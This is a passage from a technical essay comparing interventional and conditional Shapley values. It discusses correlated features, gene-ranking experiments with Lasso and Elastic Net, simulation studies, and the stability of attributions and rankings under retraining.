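Correlation causes another problem, even in an additive model. When two continuous features rise and fall together, the data contain few cases that separate their effects. In the licence example, by contrast, the data determine both terms of the model despite the missing combination. Comparing children with unlicensed adults gives the 2 points for age, and comparing adults with and without a licence gives the 3 points for the licence.

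Suppose an analyst fits a linear model to n rows by least squares, with two standardised features and noise of standard deviation σ. The standard error of each weight is approximately

σ / √(n·(1 − ρ²))

With 100 rows and σ = 5, the standard error of each weight is 0.5 when the features are independent, 0.83 at a correlation of 0.8 and 3.5 at 0.99. When the correlation is positive, the errors in the two weights tend to have opposite signs, so the predictions remain accurate while the weights vary widely. The errors also affect interventional values, because each value is a weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its mean.

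Curved additive models have the same problem, known as concurvity. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) explains that if some combination of terms adds up to zero on the data, adding it to a fitted model doesn't change any prediction. For example, if x₂ always equals x₁², adding 10·x₁² to the first term and subtracting 10·x₂ from the second changes the interventional values but not the predictions.

One remedy is to penalise correlation between the model's fitted terms during training. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes such a penalty, which its developers say can stabilise the terms without much loss of accuracy. In a linear model with two nearly identical features, the terms can be uncorrelated only if one weight is close to zero. The penalty would therefore give one feature almost all the credit, with little basis in the data for choosing which.

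Rozenfeld attributes the weaknesses of interventional values to sparse data and poor extrapolation, and regards both as practical problems that analysts can often at least partly fix. Of the two, only sparse data is a problem for additive models.

### Which value finds the real drivers and stays stable?

A biologist who ranks genes for further testing cares about the genes and uses the fitted model only to find them. Chen and colleagues built a test for this case in 2020, using real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose 40 of the genes at random as the causal genes and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 measurements plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso model, ranked all the genes by average absolute Shapley value, and counted how many causal genes appeared near the top.

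Both rankings were better than chance, and the conditional one found more causal genes at each position in the list. This is probably because Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and give the others a weight of zero. If Lasso drops a causal gene, that gene's interventional value is zero, like those of hundreds of irrelevant genes, but its conditional value isn't, because the dropped gene helps to predict the one Lasso kept.

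A pair of standardised genes with a correlation of 0.9 shows how far this can help. Suppose only the first is causal, but Lasso keeps only the second. Relative to the importance the second gene would have under the interventional version, the average absolute values are:

| Gene | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, dropped by Lasso | 0 | 0.45 |
| Not causal, kept by Lasso | 1 | 0.63 |

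The conditional version raises the causal gene above the irrelevant ones but still ranks it below the non-causal gene that Lasso kept. In a pair like this, the gene that the model uses always ranks higher unless the two are perfectly correlated. When Lasso keeps the causal gene, the conditional version also raises its non-causal partner. Sharing credit helps a researcher who can test several candidates from each group, but it cannot identify the causal gene within a group.

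The interventional Shapley values of an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated features, recovered the causal genes about as well as the conditional values of a Lasso model, and took seconds instead of hours. Chen and colleagues therefore preferred switching to the Elastic Net over changing the type of Shapley value.

#### Later tests on simulated drivers

The gene experiment used a linear outcome in which every causal gene had the same effect. Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2021), three of whom had worked on that experiment, ran a broader test in *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*. They created 240 datasets with independent features, groups of correlated features or real gene measurements, and with outcomes ranging from linear to strongly nonlinear. They compared boosted trees and neural networks explained by SHAP with three linear methods, including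 ranking genes by their Elastic Net weights.

With independent features and a linear outcome, every method found all the true features. With nonlinear outcomes, SHAP applied to the complex models did significantly better than the linear methods. When the genes were as strongly correlated as in real patients, all the methods tended to do poorly and their results varied widely.

Janizek and colleagues trained twenty models of each type on resampled versions of the same data. Within each type, a model's test error was not significantly correlated with its success at finding the true genes. Averaging many models did help, because credit for accidental correlates varied between models and tended to cancel out, while credit for the true genes remained. The experiment didn't compare the two Shapley values, but it suggests that relying on a single fitted model may matter as much as which Shapley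 value is used.

In the 2026 simulations by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, an Elastic Net did well when the outcome was linear, and had the lowest prediction error of the six models tested. When the outcome was additive but curved, with terms such as x² and sin(2x), conditional Shapley importance computed from the Elastic Net identified only about half of the features with nonzero importance, and the more flexible models did much better. An Elastic Net can spread credit over correlated features, but it fits only straight lines unless the analyst adds curved terms.

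#### Simulations that take conditional values as the truth

Simulations by Aas and colleagues in 2019 appear to show that assuming independence gives wrong answers even for a linear model. In the simplest simulation, the outcome was x₁ + x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise, and the three features were normally distributed with the same correlation between every pair. They fitted an ordinary linear regression to 2,000 rows, explained 100 new cases, and repeated this ten times. When the correlation was above 0.05, the version of Kernel SHAP that assumes independence had a larger average error than every alternative.

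But Aas and colleagues defined the true answer as the conditional Shapley value. Kernel SHAP with the independence assumption estimates the interventional value, so most of its "error" is the difference between the two definitions. For this model, the exact difference averages about 0.05 per feature at a correlation of 0.05, rises to about 0.33 near 0.65, and falls to 0.11 at 0.98. It falls at high correlation because the three features have equal weights and become almost identical, so both definitions give them nearly the same credit.

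In a harder simulation with ten features, the outcome was a sum of step functions of nine of them, and the features had skewed distributions with many extreme values. Aas and colleagues fitted boosted trees and measured the average absolute error of each method:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Assumes independence | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
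| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical for up to three known features, Gaussian for more | 0.199 |

These results are good evidence about how to estimate conditional values, and in particular that the tested version of TreeSHAP did not capture the dependence between features. They don't show that conditional values are better explanations, because the tests treated those values as correct. The tenth feature, for example, had no effect on the outcome, but it was correlated with the others, so a method that gave it zero would have counted as wrong. Janzing and colleagues made the opposite choice in the same year and took the interventional closed form as correct.

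Estimating conditional importance also remains difficult when features are strongly correlated. In a 2026 simulation, Gnasso calculated confidence intervals that should contain the true importance 95% of the time. For two strongly correlated features, the intervals for conditional importance contained it only 77% and 70% of the time. The intervals for interventional importance, which is a different quantity, contained its true value at least 90% of the time. Both methods identified the same features as irrelevant.

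#### Stability under retraining

With a known feature distribution, one can calculate how much each Shapley value varies when an analyst refits a linear model to new data. For two standardised, jointly normal features, the variance of an attribution, averaged over inputs and over the two features, is

interventional: (σ²/n) / (1 − ρ²)

conditional: (σ²/n) · (1 − ½·ρ²)

Correlation therefore makes interventional values less stable and conditional values slightly more stable. For the earlier fit, with 100 rows and noise of standard deviation 5, the typical errors are as follows.

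| Correlation | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 3.54 | 0.36 |

These figures leave out the error from estimating the means and correlations, which affects conditional values more. Even so, the figures and the near-duplicate example are both evidence for using conditional values if attributions should stay similar after retraining.

Rankings are harder to stabilise than attributions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features.

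The short proof assumes that, for two correlated features A and B, training can produce one model in which A is more important and another in which B is. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say A. A stable ranking then puts A first for both models. This contradicts faithfulness, which requires B to come first for the second model. Caraker and colleagues have checked the proof by computer.

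The conclusion depends on the assumption that both kinds of model occur. This assumption is easy to justify when the two features play identical roles in the data, because swapping them turns any model into an equally accurate one with the opposite ranking. It fails if the training procedure always produces the same model or is inherently biased toward one feature. For example, least squares always produces the same weights on a fixed dataset, so its ranking can change only if the data change.

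The proof doesn't use correlation, but correlation makes opposite rankings more likely. In the running example, x₁ has three times the true weight of x₂. If an analyst repeatedly collects 100 new rows with the same noise as before and refits the model, x₂ gets the larger weight in about 10% of the fits at a correlation of 0.8, but in only 0.2% if the features are independent. With 1,000 rows, a reversal is very unlikely even at 0.8. The two rankings are about equally likely only when the features are equally or almost equally important.

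Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They also estimate how strongly different models favour one feature of a correlated group. For boosted trees, their idealised formula for the ratio between the favoured feature and the others is 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. In their experiment with one-split trees, which form an additive model, the measured ratio was only 2.0. They say that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, so that the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation. This claim is too strong, because a Lasso with a small enough penalty keeps both features in the running example.

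They extend the result to conditional values when the correlated features have equal causal effects. In the example of the two genes, if Lasso keeps one gene in some fits and the other in the rest, their ranking reverses under both versions. But the conditional values only switch between 0.63 and 0.45, while the interventional ones switch between 1 and 0. As the correlation approaches 1, the two genes' conditional values become equal, and the reversal no longer matters in practice. Conditional values can therefore be more stable without contradicting the theorem, which concerns the order of the features and not the size of the change.

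Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each feature's importance over at least 25 independently trained models and reporting ties. The average describes how important a feature tends to be in models produced by the same training procedure, which may differ from its importance in the particular model a bank used to reject an applicant.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose keeping only the comparisons on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. They trained five neural networks on data in which two features with a correlation of 0.75 played identical roles. Four of the networks ranked the two features in the same order, and averaging all five gave attributions of 4.65 and 3.90, as if one feature were more important. The network that disagreed had the second-lowest test error. The researchers' method leaves such a pair unranked, and they can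 apply it to linear and additive regressions without training many models.

In the running example, even a very small tolerance for error would leave the interventional ranking undecided. With the true weights of 3 and 1, the attributions of x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 2. Weights of about 2.68 and 1.34 make the attributions equal and, when the correlation is 0.8, raise the mean squared error by only 0.044, or 0.3% of the variance of the predictions. If the features were independent, a tie would raise the error by at least 0.2.

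The conditional ranking, by contrast, cannot change at all. At the input (5, 12) with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values for any weights w₁ and w₂ are

φ₁ = 0.2·w₁ + 0.4·w₂

φ₂ = 0.8·w₁ + 1.6·w₂

so x₂ always receives four times as much as x₁. All linear models agree on this ratio, but only because it doesn't depend on their weights. This is a coincidence of the input and the correlation, and at (7, 11) the ratio does depend on the weights. It is an extreme case of how conditional values can gain stability by carrying less information about the model.
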